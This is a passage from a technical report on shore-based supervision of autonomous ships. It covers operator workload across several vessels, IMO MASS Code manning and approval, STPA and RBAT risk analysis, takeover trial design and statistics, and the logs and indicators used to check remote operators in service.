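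*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes an operator who supervises six ships on the open ocean and spends about 10 minutes on each to inspect them all every hour. That schedule leaves little or no time to respond to an alarm. The review also finds that monitoring even one uncrewed ship is difficult with current interfaces.

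MUNIN's researchers tested the idea. *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes a workstation with six screens, where each ship had a dashboard of nine panels marked green, yellow or red. The first two rounds of simulator trials examined single events on one ship, such as another vessel failing to give way. *From desk to field* reports trials with only four master mariners and a ship's engineer.

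In a third round, in May 2015, participants dealt with several alerts at once, on one or two ships, while also handling routine work such as radio calls. They generally managed by deciding what to do first, although parallel events demanded more of their attention. MacKinnon and colleagues asked whether one operator could manage six ships when two events coincided, and recorded the result as "inconclusive due to limited data analysis".

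They were nevertheless confident that the design allowed safe monitoring of six ships, and reported that the tests gave no reason to reject the idea. That is weak support, because a small trial can easily miss a problem that would appear over thousands of watches. The scenarios also never included simultaneous alerts from three ships.

As of December 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator could robustly supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Most remote operations centres still had one operator per vessel. The best controlled evidence came from an experiment by Veitch and colleagues, in which participants did worse with three vessels than with one.

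In July 2025, the Norwegian remote operations company Massterly received approval to operate one ship from shore, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. That October, it received approval for two ships per operator, and in February 2026 it began a trial with three: the container ship Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese.

The trial moves the chief engineer's job ashore but leaves navigation aboard, so it does not fill the gap that Christensen and colleagues identified. MarineLink's *Kongsberg Maritime Gains Approval to Move Chief Engineer Role to Shore* reports that the master and navigator stay on each ship. The technician ashore sees a combined view of all three ships and switches to a "high attention mode" when one needs help. If a small boat appears ahead of another ship in the meantime, that ship, unlike the example ship, has people on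 its bridge to avoid it.

### When a second ship calls

Suppose, for illustration, that each ship calls for its operator's attention once every two hours on average, that each call takes six minutes to handle, and that calls are random and independent. While the operator handles one call, each of the other ships has about a 5% chance of calling. With N ships, r calls per hour from each and t hours to handle a call, the chance that at least one other ship calls during that time is 1 − e^(−(N − 1)rt).

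| Ships per operator | Share of the watch spent on calls | Chance that another ship calls during one intervention | Interventions interrupted in an eight-hour watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 15% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 30% | 22% | 5.3 |

Doubling the ships from three to six makes interruptions almost five times as common, because there are twice as many interventions and each is more than twice as likely to be interrupted. The second column alone could mislead a manager into giving an operator more ships, because an operator with six appears idle for 70% of the watch.

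Whether an interruption is dangerous depends on how long the second ship can wait. When the example ship meets an oncoming vessel of its own speed, the operator has 750 seconds and needs 180, which leaves enough time to spend six minutes on another ship first. In the encounter with a small craft at 4 knots, the operator can wait only 108 seconds before starting. If the second call is equally likely to come at any point in a six-minute intervention, an operator who finishes with the first ship before turning to the second will be too late about 70% of the time. Leaving the first ship halfway through could be just as dangerous.

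The longer an intervention lasts, the more likely another ship is to call before the operator is free. If a failed rudder occupies the operator for half an hour, the chance rises to 39% with three ships and 71% with six. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely assisted road vehicles, raises the same problem and leaves open how many extra operators the rest of a group of N vehicles require when one needs a takeover. The number could be as high as N − 1.

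### Why the calculation is too hopeful

The formula assumes that ships call for help independently of one another, but ships on the same coast share the same weather. Suppose heavy rain makes each ship call every 20 minutes instead of every two hours. Six ships then generate 108 minutes of work an hour, and the queue grows until the rain stops. Three ships generate 54 minutes, which is barely manageable if nothing takes longer than expected. The operator is also likely to work more slowly, because rain makes the radar and camera pictures harder to read.

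Traffic can have the same effect. If a dozen fishing boats leave harbour at dawn, every ship passing nearby may reach its traffic limit within the same hour. The six ships also run identical software, so an update that misidentifies a new type of buoy will do so on all of them.

A fault at the centre affects every ship it supervises. Suppose a power failure cuts off six example ships on the open coast for five minutes. After three minutes without contact, all six slow to 4 knots. When the power returns, the operator must check the traffic around each ship before letting it resume. If each check takes six minutes, the last ship waits half an hour for its turn, and any ship that needs help has to compete for the operator's attention with five that only need permission to resume.

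Ramidi therefore argues that companies should staff their centres for credible worst-case demand instead of average workload. Porathe went further in Hansa, imagining a ship that calls for help when all operators are busy, and concluded that designers should always assume the centre could be unmanned. That is sound advice for designing the ship, but it doesn't justify understaffing the centre. A fallback response limits the danger while nobody answers, and the owner should not routinely use it at busy times as a substitute for another operator.

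An owner can make it less likely that several ships need attention at once by giving each operator ships in different waters, so that one storm is less likely to reach them all. The operator then has to know several coasts well. Separating the ships also doesn't stop a fault in the centre or in shared software from affecting several of them at once.

### Manning documents and the master plan

IMO's MASS Code does not set a ratio of ships to supervisors. A centre needs a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship it operates, specifying the people required for that ship. When deciding the numbers, the administration should consider fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. A centre that operates several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, which must be approved by every administration that issued one of the manning documents.

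The master plan is important because manning documents can each be correct even when the same person is counted more than once. Three documents might each require one remote operator, and the owner might name the same operator in all three. Only a plan covering all the ships would reveal this. The Code gives little detail about the plan's contents, but a useful plan should go beyond a staff rota and name, for every watch, who supervises each ship and who takes over the others when one needs that person's full attention.

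Joint approval also gives cautious administrations some influence. If three ships at one desk fly three different flags, any of the three administrations can refuse a plan it considers too thin. The owner could then move the strict administration's ship to another desk and leave the other two as they were.

IMO lets the administration decide whether a centre's approval must be reviewed when a second ship is added (Part II, paragraph 6.4.2). For the example ship, the review should be automatic, because the 180-second figure is based on an operator who supervises no other ship.

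Under the Code's provisions on alerts, a workstation for several ships should organise alerts by ship and let the operator delegate the alerts of selected ships to another workstation. Abnormal conditions that concern more than one ship should count as alarms. For example, mist that might produce a warning when it surrounds one ship would produce an alarm when it surrounds two. This draws attention to shared problems early, when delegation is most useful. However, the Code covers the means to delegate but not whether a colleague is free at the other workstation, so the master plan has to include that person.

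The Code's risk assessment has a similar gap, because its provision on events that affect several systems at once refers to the systems of one ship. A fleet owner should extend the assessment to events that affect several ships at once.

### Four ways to limit the load

The simplest limit is a fixed cap, such as three ships per operator. A surveyor can check it by counting, and an owner cannot use the day's traffic to justify an exception. But an operator may be able to supervise more than three ships on an empty ocean and be unable to supervise even two at a ferry crossing. Owners may also treat the maximum as the normal workload.

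Varying the ratio by voyage phase fits the work better. Porathe suggests scheduling each operator's shift so that port entrances and narrow passages alternate with open water, and giving the operator fewer ships during the difficult parts. The example ship's envelope already requires an operator who supervises no other ship during the ferry crossing. This period lasts 35 minutes, including the time the operator needs to build up a picture of the traffic. If a sister ship arrives 20 minutes behind, the two periods overlap by 15 minutes. The second ship can avoid the overlap by slowing from 12 to 8 knots over the preceding six nautical miles, or a second operator can supervise it.

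Timetables slip, so the plan has to specify which of these will happen. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remotely driven trucks and found that demand for operators also came in peaks, and that the best ratio of operators to trucks depended on fleet size, operating hours and the level of service required. A truck can wait in the yard until a remote driver is free, so a peak in trucking is expensive but not dangerous. But a ship approaching a ferry route has to slow down well in advance.

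A reserve operator can take calls that overlap. With six ships and the illustrative figures above, a lone operator faces a second call in 22% of interventions. If a reserve is free to take that call, a ship has to wait only when two others call during the same six minutes, which happens in about 3% of interventions. The benefit shrinks if too many desks share the reserve. Under MUNIN's plan, one relief operator served five desks with six ships each. On the same figures, second calls from those desks would occupy the relief operator for about 20 minutes of every hour, even in good weather. Also covering a 45-minute break for each of the five operators would take nearly half of the relief operator's eight-hour watch.

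The owner can also separate monitoring from takeover. MUNIN proposed that each operator watch six ships from an individual workstation and give high-level commands, while a team in the situation room took direct control of a ship in trouble. The operator could then keep watching the other five. By contrast, a study of operators' skills published by the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) includes a role that combines managing a fleet with taking direct control on demand.

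Handing an emergency to a separate team works only if the operator stays with the other ships. In the arrangement that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, the operator in charge goes into the situation room with the captain, because the operator knows what has been happening. Somebody else then has to watch the remaining five ships. The owner also has to include the time the takeover team takes to understand the situation in the total time needed. A situation room can handle only one emergency at a time. Rødseth's plan had one room for every 30 ships, while the centre that Kretschmann and colleagues costed had one for every 18.

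For three example ships on the same coast, a cautious arrangement would combine these measures. One operator would watch the ships on the open coast. A second would take any ship that was at the ferry crossing, in a harbour approach or in trouble, and the ships would slow down so that no two needed the second operator at once. Two desks need 11.4 employees, or 3.8 per ship, compared with 5.7 per ship if each has its own operator and 1.9 if one operator watches all three. The owner would need a third fewer operators than with one per ship, whereas having one operator watch all three would need two-thirds fewer.

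## Testing supervision before approval

Before the example ship carries cargo, its owner has to convince the flag administration that the operators can do what the design requires. The published response-time experiments used other vessels and other tasks, so the owner needs evidence from this ship, this centre and these operators. Good test results alone are not enough, because they don't show which risks the tests covered.

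### The claim and its parts

The owner's main claim could read, "Wherever the design relies on a person, that person can detect the problem, understand it and act in time." The first clause limits the claim, so the owner does not have to prove that an operator can prevent every accident. For example, the claim does not cover the small-craft encounter at 12 knots, where the operator has too little time and the owner has to rely on software or a lower speed.

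Engineers build an assurance argument by splitting such a claim into subclaims small enough to test, and attaching evidence to each one. They also write down likely rebuttals, which are reasons a subclaim could be false even if its evidence is sound.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Likely rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has listed every situation that depends on an operator | Risk assessment, checked against the task allocation summary | Nobody thought of a capsized dinghy |
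| The operator detects the problem | Trials in which the software misses something and no alarm sounds | The operators knew that something was going to happen |
| The operator understands it | Questions put to operators while the simulator is paused | They repeated what was on the screen, and the screen was wrong |
| The operator acts in time | Complete takeover times, compared with the shortest time available | Six quick operators say little about the seventh |
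| The ship obeys | Override tests at sea, with a slow link and with the main software frozen | The sea was calm and the link was good |

The owner can answer a rebuttal by adding evidence or narrowing the claim. If every trial took place in daylight, the owner can repeat some at night or limit the operational envelope to daylight. The hardest claim to defend is that the list of situations is complete, because nobody can plan a trial for a situation that nobody has written down.

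### Five steps to approval

IMO divides approval into five steps, which may overlap. The table lists the main documents for each step, with suggestions for what an owner who relies on operators should settle at that step.

| Step | Main documents | What to settle about supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, outline risk assessment, first version of the approval basis (the requirements the ship has to meet) | Which encounters depend on an operator |
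| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, task allocation summary, list of deviations from existing rules, verification and validation plan | Which trials to run and what counts as a pass |
| Testing and simulation | Procedures before each test, reports afterwards | Whether the operators passed |
| Final approval | Final design documents, updated risk assessment and task allocation summary, the owner's statement of compliance | Which limits and staffing conditions the results justify |
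| Operation | Updates when the concept or its assumptions change | Which trials to repeat |

The verification and validation plan is the most important of these documents for supervision. Under the Code, the owner should use it to verify that the mitigation measures in the risk assessment are effective. An owner who lists the operator's veto as a safeguard therefore has to test the veto. The Code lists matters that the plan should consider, including unexpected inputs, reactions to faults and fallback states. The list doesn't include how well operators perform, so the owner has to add that.

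The plan should also include the pass marks, because the administration approves the plan but receives the test reports only "for information". IMO also allows the owner to update the plan and the approval basis in light of the results. This is sensible when a test exposes a design fault, but it also means that an owner whose operators missed five boats out of 60 could propose a new pass mark of 90%, which those results would meet. The administration should accept a new pass mark only for new trials.

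A ship can't complete full-scale tests without sailing, and it needs a certificate to sail. The Code therefore provides for provisional certificates for the ship and the centre, valid for a period and an area that the administration specifies. The owner first has to test the individual systems and have any simulation results accepted. The full-scale tests should have extra layers of protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final design.

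For the example ship, the obvious extra safeguard is a crew aboard who can stop a bad turn. The test then differs from normal service in two ways: the master is on the ship, as required whenever anyone else is aboard, and the operator ashore knows that someone else can prevent a collision. The crew could agree not to step in until another vessel is within a set distance, and the owner should count each intervention as a failure of remote supervision.

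Simulation is recommended before full-scale tests but should not replace them. A simulator is the only safe place to repeat a near-collision dozens of times, while a few takeovers at sea can show whether the simulator is accurate. If the simulated ship starts to turn 20 seconds after an order and the real one takes 35, the ship started to turn 15 seconds too early in every simulated takeover.

The Code provides for involving remote operators in validation to ensure "practical usability and operational soundness". An owner could arguably satisfy this provision with an afternoon of demonstrations. Measuring whether operators act in time takes much more work, and the risk assessment should determine where to do it.

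### Finding out how supervision could fail

The risk methods that IMO cites include System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply it. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a problem of control. They look for broken parts and also for orders that could lead to an accident, including correct orders given at the wrong moment.

The method has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to avoid, draw the control structure (which people and systems control which others, and what feedback they receive), identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios in which those actions could occur.

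In the starboard crossing, the software has missed a fishing boat to starboard. The hazard is that the ship comes too close to another vessel. The control structure includes the operator, the collision-avoidance software, the rudder and engine, and the sensors that report to both the operator and the software.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. They apply to the operator's orders as follows.

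| Type of unsafe action | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Not giving the order | Lets the turn go ahead, towards the fishing boat |
| Giving the order | Cancels the turn and does nothing else, so the ship stays on a collision course with the crossing vessel |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | Cancels when the ship is halfway through the turn and pointing at the fishing boat |
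| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Slows the ship, then restores full speed before the fishing boat is clear |

This already shows that giving the operator only a cancel button is a design fault. Cancelling the turn avoids the fishing boat but not the vessel that made the turn necessary, so the operator also needs a quick way to order another action, such as slowing down.

The fourth step is to work out why an operator would let the turn go ahead. According to a presentation published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, controllers choose their actions using a model of the process they control, and accidents often happen when this model is wrong. The chart shows what the software has detected, so if the software misses a boat to starboard, the operator may believe that the water there is empty. In another scenario, the operator sees the boat on camera and assumes that the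 software has detected it too.

The first scenario is another reason to show operators unfiltered camera and radar pictures, and the second means the screen should mark which objects the software has taken into account. Both requirements can go into the verification and validation plan.

STPA treats the human operator as one more controller who can give unsafe orders, not as a safeguard, so an analyst cannot dismiss the missed boat by writing "the operator will notice". This makes it a good method for designing trials, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a ship is safe enough, because it lists scenarios without their likelihood. A guide from VTT, a Finnish research institute, adds a scoring method to pick out the most critical results. Zhang and Xu (2025) reviewed 100 studies and found that unsafe human control actions concentrate in takeovers and emergencies, so an owner with little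 time could start there.

### Counting the operator as a safeguard

The other method, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), does count safeguards. EMSA commissioned it from DNV to help national administrations analyse and approve early designs. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 steps that lead to a risk level based on three factors: how often the ship is exposed to the danger, how bad the worst outcome would be, and how effective the safeguards are. The method does not estimate how often software will fail, because hidden design faults make that figure too uncertain.

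Suppose the example ship meets small fishing boats near its route on one voyage in 20, which counts as medium exposure. A collision could kill both people in the boat, so the severity is "catastrophic", the highest level on the scale. A speed limit may not reduce the severity. In an example by Kvinnesland and colleagues, keeping below 5 knots makes a collision with another ship much less serious, but a collision with a small craft could still kill several people.

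The analyst then goes through the proposed safeguards. An operator can help with more than one of them, but each needs its own independent way of detecting the problem.

| Proposed safeguard | How it detects the boat | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The navigation software checks its own plan | It uses the data in which it missed the boat | None for this hazard |
| A separate radar program stops the ship | Its own analysis of the radar picture | Yes, if the boat shows up on radar |
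| The operator responds to the radar program's alarm | The same analysis | None, because the analyst has already counted it |
| The operator watches the camera pictures and cancels the turn | The operator's own observation | Yes, if the operator is watching continuously and has time |

With no credited safeguards, effectiveness is rated "low". Each credited safeguard raises the rating by one level, so the two in the table bring it to "medium". If the boat is wooden and barely visible on radar, the rating drops to "moderate". If the operator is also on standby and the alarm never sounds, it drops back to "low".

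Kvinnesland and colleagues call continuous watching "active" supervision and standby "passive" supervision. They expect passive supervision to be one level less effective in many scenarios. The owner has to write the duty into job descriptions and procedures, so an analyst cannot assume active supervision for a ship whose operator also has paperwork to do.

The analyst also asks whether the operator can perceive the situation, make sense of it, choose a response and carry it out. Missing or misleading information, too many options, or too little time can each disqualify the operator as a safeguard. In this crossing, an operator who is following the traffic has enough time, since cancelling the turn takes about 85 seconds and the countdown lasts three minutes. However, a camera lens covered in salt might be an obstacle. If the dirty lens is also why the software missed the boat, the operator's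 view is no longer independent, and the analyst has to assess that case separately.

Counting this way prevents an owner from claiming three layers of protection by listing the same person three times. In their example of a ship without a valid voyage plan, Kvinnesland and colleagues propose three safeguards but count only two, because the third might share a fault with one of the others.

The result is still rather coarse, because a safeguard either qualifies or doesn't, depending on whether the analyst "feels confident". An operator who notices nine boats in ten can therefore get the same credit as one who notices 999 in 1,000. The one-level rule comes from an industrial standard, IEC 61511, whose lowest safety level allows up to one failure in ten demands. This suggests that an operator should be at least 90% reliable to count as a safeguard, which the owner can test.

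When assessing a second safeguard, the analyst assumes that the first one had no effect. In practice, an operator who sees the radar program slow the ship may lose a minute waiting to find out whether that is enough. A takeover trial can include this case.

### Designing a takeover trial

The owner could run most of the trials at the centre's own desks, connected to a simulator of the example ship. The participants should be the operators who will do the job. Each operator works an ordinary eight-hour watch, and any event comes near the end of it. Some watches have no event, so an operator who reaches the seventh hour can't assume one is coming.

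| Event | What the operator sees | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| The software plans a turn towards a boat it has missed | A normal countdown, with the boat visible only on camera | The operator cancels the turn in time and keeps clear of both vessels |
| A camera picture freezes in rain | A clear view that is four minutes old | The operator notices and slows the ship |
| The steering gradually weakens | A normal track, with more and more rudder | The operator acts before the rudder reaches its limit |
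| The radar program slows the ship, but not enough | A ship that seems to be dealing with the problem | The operator orders it to stop in time |
| An alarm mistakes a wave for a boat | A collision warning | The operator checks and lets the ship continue |
| Nothing happens | An empty sea | The operator does not take over needlessly |

Operators cannot pass the test by braking whenever they are in doubt, because it includes the false alarm and the empty watch. Braking when in doubt would otherwise be a safe habit in the simulator, where there is no schedule to keep and no ship close behind.

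Testers should time the whole takeover, which for a silent failure starts long before any alarm. Some operators will never respond, and testers have to record those trials as failures. Leaving them out because they have no response time excludes the worst performances from the average.

Response time alone can be a misleading measure of supervision. One operator might cancel the turn after 40 seconds and then hit the crossing vessel, while another might react far too late and avoid a collision only because the fishing boat moves away. The plan should therefore require both that the operator gives the order in time and that the ship keeps a safe distance from every vessel.

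To measure situation awareness, testers can pause the simulator, blank the screens and ask which vessel will pass closest, what the ship will do next and which sensor is unreliable. They should do this in separate runs, because operators learn from the questions where to look. Operators can rate their workload at the end of the watch. Observers can score what operators do, for example whether they compare the radar with the cameras. In a doctoral thesis, Lynch developed behavioural markers for crewless ship operations that could serve as a starting point.

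The owner can repeat a smaller number of events at sea under the provisional certificate. Under the Code, the plan should ensure that testing adds no hazards, so the "fishing boat" should be an empty dinghy or exist only in the data. A dinghy is better for testing the sensors, but a boat that exists only in the data is easier to position precisely.

### How many trials are enough?

If an operator succeeds with probability R in each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. When R is 0.95, the chance of 59 straight successes is just under 5%, so an owner who sees 59 successes and no failures can claim at least 95% reliability with 95% confidence. Claiming a reliability of at least R with the same confidence takes at least ln 0.05 / ln R trials without a failure.

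| Successes without a failure | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

With one event in each eight-hour watch, 59 trials would occupy one desk around the clock for about 20 days, and 299 trials would take about 100 days. If half the watches have no event, both periods double. An owner can realistically plan for the shorter programme, but the 299 trials needed for 99% would be a serious expense for a company with one small ship.

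Even operators who are 99% reliable have a 45% chance of failing this test by making at least one error in 59 trials. To allow for this, the plan can permit one failure in 93 trials, which supports the same 95% claim. The owner must not repeat the 59 trials until one series is perfect. Operators who are only 95% reliable would pass a single series about 5% of the time, but would have a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

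All these figures assume that the trials are independent, which is hard for a small centre to achieve. A desk for one ship needs about six operators. Ten trials each would give 60 results, which would be enough for the 95% claim if repeated trials with the same operator were independent.

But suppose that one operator in 20 always misses boats of this kind and the other 19 never do. An operator chosen at random is 95% reliable. If 60 different operators take one trial each, the chance that all of them succeed is about 5%, as it should be. If six operators take ten trials each, the chance is 74%, because repeated trials with the same person show little about other operators, and the group passes whenever it includes no one who misses these boats.

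Repetition also removes the surprise. An operator who has let the ship turn towards a hidden boat once will look for hidden boats in every later trial, so only the first trial of each kind tests how that operator reacts to something unexpected.

The owner could borrow qualified operators from other centres, although they would need time to learn the ship. Or it could test everyone who will work at the desk and limit the claim to those named people, with a new trial for each recruit. This avoids guessing about untested operators, but a few trials per person still can't establish high reliability for any of them.

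If the 59 successes cover six kinds of event, they support 95% reliability only for that mix. Ten successes in one kind of event support only 74% reliability for that kind, and successes in easy events can hide a lack of evidence about difficult ones. The owner should run most of the trials on the events for which the risk assessment depends most on the operator.

### What the BOAUT project found

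The Boundaries of Autonomy (BOAUT) project examined whether people ashore can detect and diagnose a dangerous deviation by an autonomous ship in time to respond, which is almost exactly the question an owner has to answer. The project's journal paper supports a more modest conclusion than the University of York's project summary, *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)*, which says the project "demonstrated and validated" how operators can do this.

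*Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems* (Asplund and Ulfvengren, 2022) describes a study with eight operators from two Swedish government agencies, one running vessel traffic services and the other road ferries. The researchers adapted a professional traffic monitoring system to show ten scenarios in which an autonomous ship got into difficulty because of failed components, unexpected surroundings or both. Each operator worked through three to five randomly chosen scenarios in a three-hour session.

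Participants thought aloud while at least three interviewers listened, asked questions and supplied any information missing from the screen. The researchers analysed the videos for patterns in the participants' reasoning. The outcomes of the scenarios mattered little to them because they were not testing a finished design and could learn as much from a failure as from a success. The study therefore cannot show how often operators act in time.

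Its observations are still useful, and some are worrying. Several operators said that ships meet all the time and that an autonomous ship has to handle this by itself. In several cases they then failed to investigate a clear warning about such a meeting. One participant missed changes in the sensor data and realised only from the camera picture that a boat without an identification signal had approached. This participant was satisfied that the ship had changed course and saw no need to check whether the new course was right.

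Another participant dismissed a warning about a group of kayaks, reasoning that the ship should easily recognise them. When the interviewer asked whether there was really no need to worry, the participant began to describe how the kayakers might hesitate, split up or turn back. The participant knew about these risks but described them only when asked, and nobody asks such questions on a real watch.

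Asplund and Ulfvengren also saw the opposite problem: experienced operators may recognise dangers better than the ship's designers do, and so take control when the risk is still low. They suggest letting operators pass hints to the software, such as "one kayak is turning back", so that the ship can respond without a full takeover. Hints would be a useful addition to the example ship's cancel button, but they would need their own tests, since a mistaken hint could send the ship the wrong way.

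For early studies, Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend flexible scenarios and less emphasis on realism. This suits an owner who is still learning what operators need to see, because participants can ask for information that no designer thought to include. The same approach would be a mistake in an approval trial, because an interviewer who supplies missing information and asks good questions is doing part of the operator's job.

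They also point out that if a ship cannot even bring itself to a safe state, its engineers have either failed to foresee the situation or misunderstood it. Any trial is limited because testers may fail to foresee it too. The owner should therefore have outsiders, such as fishermen or pilots who know the route, invent some of the test events and keep them secret from the software's developers.

### Operators who expect trouble

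The most serious objection to takeover trials is that they overstate how well operators perform, because operators expect a test and so are more alert than on an ordinary quiet night. Even if operators respond in 60 seconds during a trial, the owner has little basis for claiming that they will do so in service.

The test works better if the operators don't know when events will come. They can agree in advance to unannounced tests within the next three months, during normal simulator watches in their training for the ship.

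The owner can also measure how much expecting an event shortens operators' response times. In half of the trials, the testers tell operators that something will happen during the watch, and in the other half they give no warning. If the warned operators take 60 seconds to respond and the others take 100, expecting an event shortens the response by at least 40 seconds. Responses in service will probably take longer than 100 seconds, so the owner should add a margin to that figure.

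Neither measure can reproduce how rare the real event is. At the earlier rate of one bad turn in every 100 watches, a trial would need 5,900 watches to produce 59 events, which would take one desk more than five years at three watches a day. Any practical trial therefore has to present problems far more often than they occur at sea, and operators will adjust to the higher rate.

The objection therefore casts more doubt on a pass than on a failure. If attentive operators who half expect trouble still miss the fishing boat, tired ones are unlikely to spot it. Participants in BOAUT overlooked warnings even though researchers had briefed them and were sitting beside them. A pass shows that the screen, the controls and the time available make a rescue possible, but only records from service can show whether operators will still be keeping watch after six quiet months.

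An administration can allow for this by weighting trial results differently for different tasks. Trials are fairly good evidence that an operator will respond to an alarm, since the alarm ends the quiet period, but much weaker evidence that an operator will notice a boat when no alarm sounds. On the open coast, the owner of the example ship could keep the operator watching for missed boats, but give that watch no credit in the risk assessment and fit a second kind of sensor to find them.

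## Checking supervision once ships are in service

Approval trials cannot show how operators will behave on an ordinary night in their second winter, so the owner and the administration need records from service. These records should allow an outsider to work out who or what made the decision in each encounter, and whether it was made in time.

### What an investigator needs from the log

Under paragraph 9.10 in Part II of IMO's MASS Code, ships' systems should log data for analysing performance, failures and incidents. The owner decides how long to keep the data, with a minimum of 30 days, and should give it to the administration or marine accident investigators on request. The owner also needs a way to keep data stored aboard safe during an accident and to recover it afterwards.

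These provisions ask for a complete record of operations but leave its contents largely to the owner. For the example ship, seven kinds of record would let an investigator follow a decision from the radar echo to the rudder.

| Record | What to save | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor picture | Radar, camera and sound data before filtering, and the software's list of objects | Whether the sensors picked up the other vessel, and when |
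| Software decision | The planned manoeuvre, the rejected alternatives, and the software's version and settings | Whether the software missed the vessel or misjudged it |
| Alert | Wording, priority, desk and time | What the operator had been told |
| Acknowledgement | Name, desk and time | Who responded |
| Control location | Every change in which desk or program could steer | Who was able to act |
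| Command | Each order, who gave it, when it left and when it arrived | Whether a delay came from the person, the link or the ship |
| Link quality | Delay, lost data and capacity on each link | Whether the operator had a live picture |

The unfiltered sensor data matters most. If the owner saves only the software's list of objects, the log won't show the investigator a boat that the software missed.

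The Code calls for the ship and the centre to indicate clearly where control lies, and for the owner to monitor the link against its stated performance. A display reading "Centre A, desk 2" would meet the first provision, but it won't help an investigator a week later unless the system also stores each change of control. The general duty to keep a complete record arguably covers this, but the owner can reduce the doubt by listing the items to be recorded in the concept of operations.

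The operator's screens need recording as well, because they may not match the ship's own data. If the operator's video froze for 20 seconds, the camera files aboard will clearly show a boat that the operator couldn't see, and the operator will look careless.

Storage is manageable. If the example ship's sensors produce 40 megabits a second after compression, that comes to 432 gigabytes a day, or about 13 terabytes in 30 days, which fits on a few ordinary disks. The ship can't send all of it ashore over an 8-megabit link, so the only full copy may be lost if the ship sinks. The owner can limit the loss by having the ship transmit a short extract, such as one radar picture a second, whenever an alert sounds.

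### A late response that hit nothing

Suppose the example ship, at 12 knots on the open coast, meets the small craft from the earlier timing example and has 100 seconds to start turning. The software cannot classify the radar echo as a boat or a buoy, so it keeps the ship on course and alerts the operator.

| Time | Seconds after the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | 0 | The software detects the object and sounds an alert at desk 2 |
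| 02:14:22 | 17 | The operator acknowledges the alert |
| 02:15:40 | 95 | The operator takes control from the software |
| 02:15:45 | 100 | The time available runs out |
| 02:15:47 | 102 | The operator orders a turn to starboard |
| 02:15:50 | 105 | The order reaches the ship |
| 02:16:10 | 125 | The ship starts to turn |

When the ship starts to turn, the craft is about 700 metres ahead and 75 seconds from a collision. The craft's skipper turns away at the same time, and the two pass safely. The response was still 25 seconds late, but an owner who counts only collisions would record no problem that night.

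Response time depends on which event the owner counts as the response. It is 17 seconds if measured to the acknowledgement and 95 seconds, just inside the limit, if measured to the takeover. It exceeds the limit only if measured to the ship's first movement. The owner should therefore define "response time" in writing before anyone has a reason to prefer one definition.

The longest delay was the 78 seconds between the acknowledgement and the takeover. The operator may have been studying the radar or waiting for a camera picture to load. The screen recording, the link data and a conversation with the operator the same morning would help to establish which.

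An investigator should also check the unfiltered radar data. If a faint echo was visible from 02:13:45, the software took 20 seconds to confirm it. An alert 20 seconds earlier would not have changed the 02:15:45 deadline, but the same operator would have missed it by only five seconds.

Comparing times this closely requires accurate clocks. If the centre's clock runs eight seconds ahead of the ship's, the takeover appears in the log at 02:15:48, after the deadline instead of before it. The owner should synchronise both clocks to satellite time and log any difference between them.

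The example ship's design allows an operator 180 seconds to intervene. The operator in this log needed only 125 seconds and was still too late, so retraining the operator would be a mistake. The owner has to lower the speed limit, improve the sensors or give the job to better software.

### Figures worth tracking

The owner needs a few figures, calculated the same way every month, to tell whether supervision is getting better or worse, because a single log can't show this.

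| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Late responses | Encounters in which the ship responded after the deadline, as a share of those that needed an operator | The figure improves if the owner recalculates the deadlines more generously |
| Missed alerts | Alerts that nobody acknowledged in time, as a share of all alerts | Operators can acknowledge an alert without reading it |
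| Unneeded overrides | Takeovers in which a replay suggests that the software would have kept clear | Reviewers know how the encounter ended, and the operator did not |
| Time outside the envelope | Minutes per 100 hours under way, including time without a required operator or link | The ship cannot count breaches of limits that it cannot measure |
| Close passes without a veto | Turns that the operator let through and that brought the ship closer to another vessel than planned | The other vessel may have caused the close pass |

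Collisions are too rare to be a useful measure for one ship. If the example ship completes 300 voyages without a collision, the owner can claim with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 1% per voyage. A ship with a 1% risk would average about three collisions in 300 voyages, a rate no administration would accept.

A fall in overrides from ten a month to two could mean that the software has improved or that operators have stopped watching. The owner should not aim for zero unneeded overrides, because an operator who intervenes only when certain will sometimes intervene too late.

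Close passes help separate the two explanations because they cover the turns in which the operator did nothing. At the error rate assumed earlier, about 11 of the example ship's roughly 11,000 turns a year are bad. A reviewer who checks 20 random turns a week would see about one of them a year. It is more efficient for a program to compare the planned and actual passing distances for every turn and give reviewers the worst cases.

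That comparison still misses boats that neither the sensors nor the operator noticed, because the log contains no passing distances for them. Shore radar and complaints from fishermen might reveal some of these boats. The owner should publish a telephone number for complaints and count the calls.

Under the Code, a company's safety management system should include internal checks on whether its procedures for autonomous functions work, and these figures belong in those checks. To maintain the agreed level of safety, the administration may also attach operating conditions to an approval. One condition could lower the speed limit after three late responses in a quarter, until the owner has explained them. Setting the number beforehand makes it harder to dismiss each late response as a one-off.

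### Surveys, and the 11 months they might miss

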